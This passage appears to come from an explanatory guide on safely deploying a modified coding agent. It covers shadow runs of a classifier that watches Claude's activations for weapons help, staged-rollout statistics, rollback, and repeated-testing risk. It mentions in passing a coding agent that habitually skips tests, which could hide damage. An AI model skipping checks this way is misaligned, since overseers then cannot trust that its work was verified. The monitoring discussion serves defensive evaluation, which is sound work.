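The next step is shadow running on live inputs. Anthropic has done this with a system that screens conversations with Claude for help with dangerous weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, in which a probe reads Claude's activations in every exchange and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger check. In the shadow run, the system flagged 0.05% of traffic, compared with 0.38% for an earlier system.

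The flag rate is a good guide to how often the system would interrupt users, but it doesn't measure how many attacks the system would miss. Cunningham and colleagues tested that separately by having people try to defeat the system.

Shadow running suits a classifier because a classifier's verdict has no effect until someone acts on it. For an agent, shadow running has the same gap as replay. The coding company can also send each new bug report to a damped copy, which works on a duplicate of the project in a sealed container. But the programmer replies only to the live agent's fix, so the company sees only the damped copy's first attempt.

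If the shadow results meet the criteria, the company can give the damped agent a small share of real work. A 5% share of the 10,000 monthly runs is 500 runs. The standard error on a 10% rate of skipping is then about 1.3 points, so the company could notice a three-point fall but not be certain of it. For the share of bugs solved, the standard error is about 1.8 points, so a two-point loss could easily go unnoticed. A failure that happens once in 1,000 runs has only a 39% chance of appearing in those 500 (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰). The company should therefore increase the share in steps and keep checking.

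A trial comparing the old and new versions of the agent should assign each project to only one version. If both versions worked on the same project, each would read notes the other had written. Runs within a project resemble each other, though, so 500 runs from a few projects provide less information than 500 unrelated runs.

A staged release can still let faults through. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) says that the company normally tries changes on small "canary" groups first. In August and September 2025, three faults in its infrastructure made Claude's answers worse. One fault sent short requests to servers meant for very long requests. At first it affected 0.8% of requests to one model, but after a routine change to how the company distributed traffic, it affected 16% in the worst hour. The company's tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers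 well from isolated mistakes.

Another of the faults appeared when Anthropic's engineers removed an old workaround because they thought they had fixed its cause, which exposed a deeper bug. The coding agent's habit of skipping tests could also be hiding a problem. If the test suite sometimes damages a database, for example, an agent that runs it more often will do more damage.

### What rollback cannot undo

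Rollback means restoring the previous version. The company has to keep everything that version needs, including its software settings, and should decide in advance who can order a rollback without a meeting. It should also be willing to roll back before it understands the fault. Anthropic could not reproduce one of its 2025 bugs on Claude Sonnet 4, but it rolled back the change on that model anyway.

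Restoring the old agent does not undo what the new one did. By the time Anthropic rolled back its faulty changes, users had received the bad answers. The coding agent might have sent an email, exposed a password or merged a faulty fix that customers have since installed. Engineers can replace the password and repair the code, but they can't recall the email or recover the customers' lost time.

The agent's notes need separate treatment. If the damped agent wrote that a test suite is unreliable, the restored agent will read that note and may act on it. Restoring the notes from before the release removes the problem but also deletes anything useful written since then. A better option is to mark every note with the version that wrote it, so that the analysts can review only the damped agent's notes. They should also mark its logs, in case someone later uses them as training data.

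### Trying again after a failed check

If the damping fails its check, the analysts will probably adjust it and try again. Each attempt gives an unsound change another chance to pass. Suppose an unsound change passes 10% of the time. If the analysts make ten independent attempts and all the changes are unsound, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65,

or about 65%. A check that stops nine out of ten bad changes will then probably let one through. To keep the chance over ten attempts near 10%, each unsound change could have only about a 1% chance of passing.

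Real attempts are rarely independent. If the analysts test ten versions of the same idea on the same recorded runs, the versions will tend to pass or fail together, which lowers the 65% chance that at least one passes. But if they look at which runs failed and adjust the next version to pass those, that version's chance of passing can rise above 10% even if it is no better.

Automated searches make far more attempts. Kramár and colleagues also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program, to try about 2,500 probe designs. They think part of the early improvement came from lucky random starting values. The winning designs also improved less on the final test data than expected from their scores during the search.

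The coding company should count every attempt, including those abandoned halfway, and make the check stricter as the number grows. It should also set aside some recorded runs that nobody looks at while adjusting the damping, and use them only once, to test the final version. If that version fails, the analysts need new runs before they try again.
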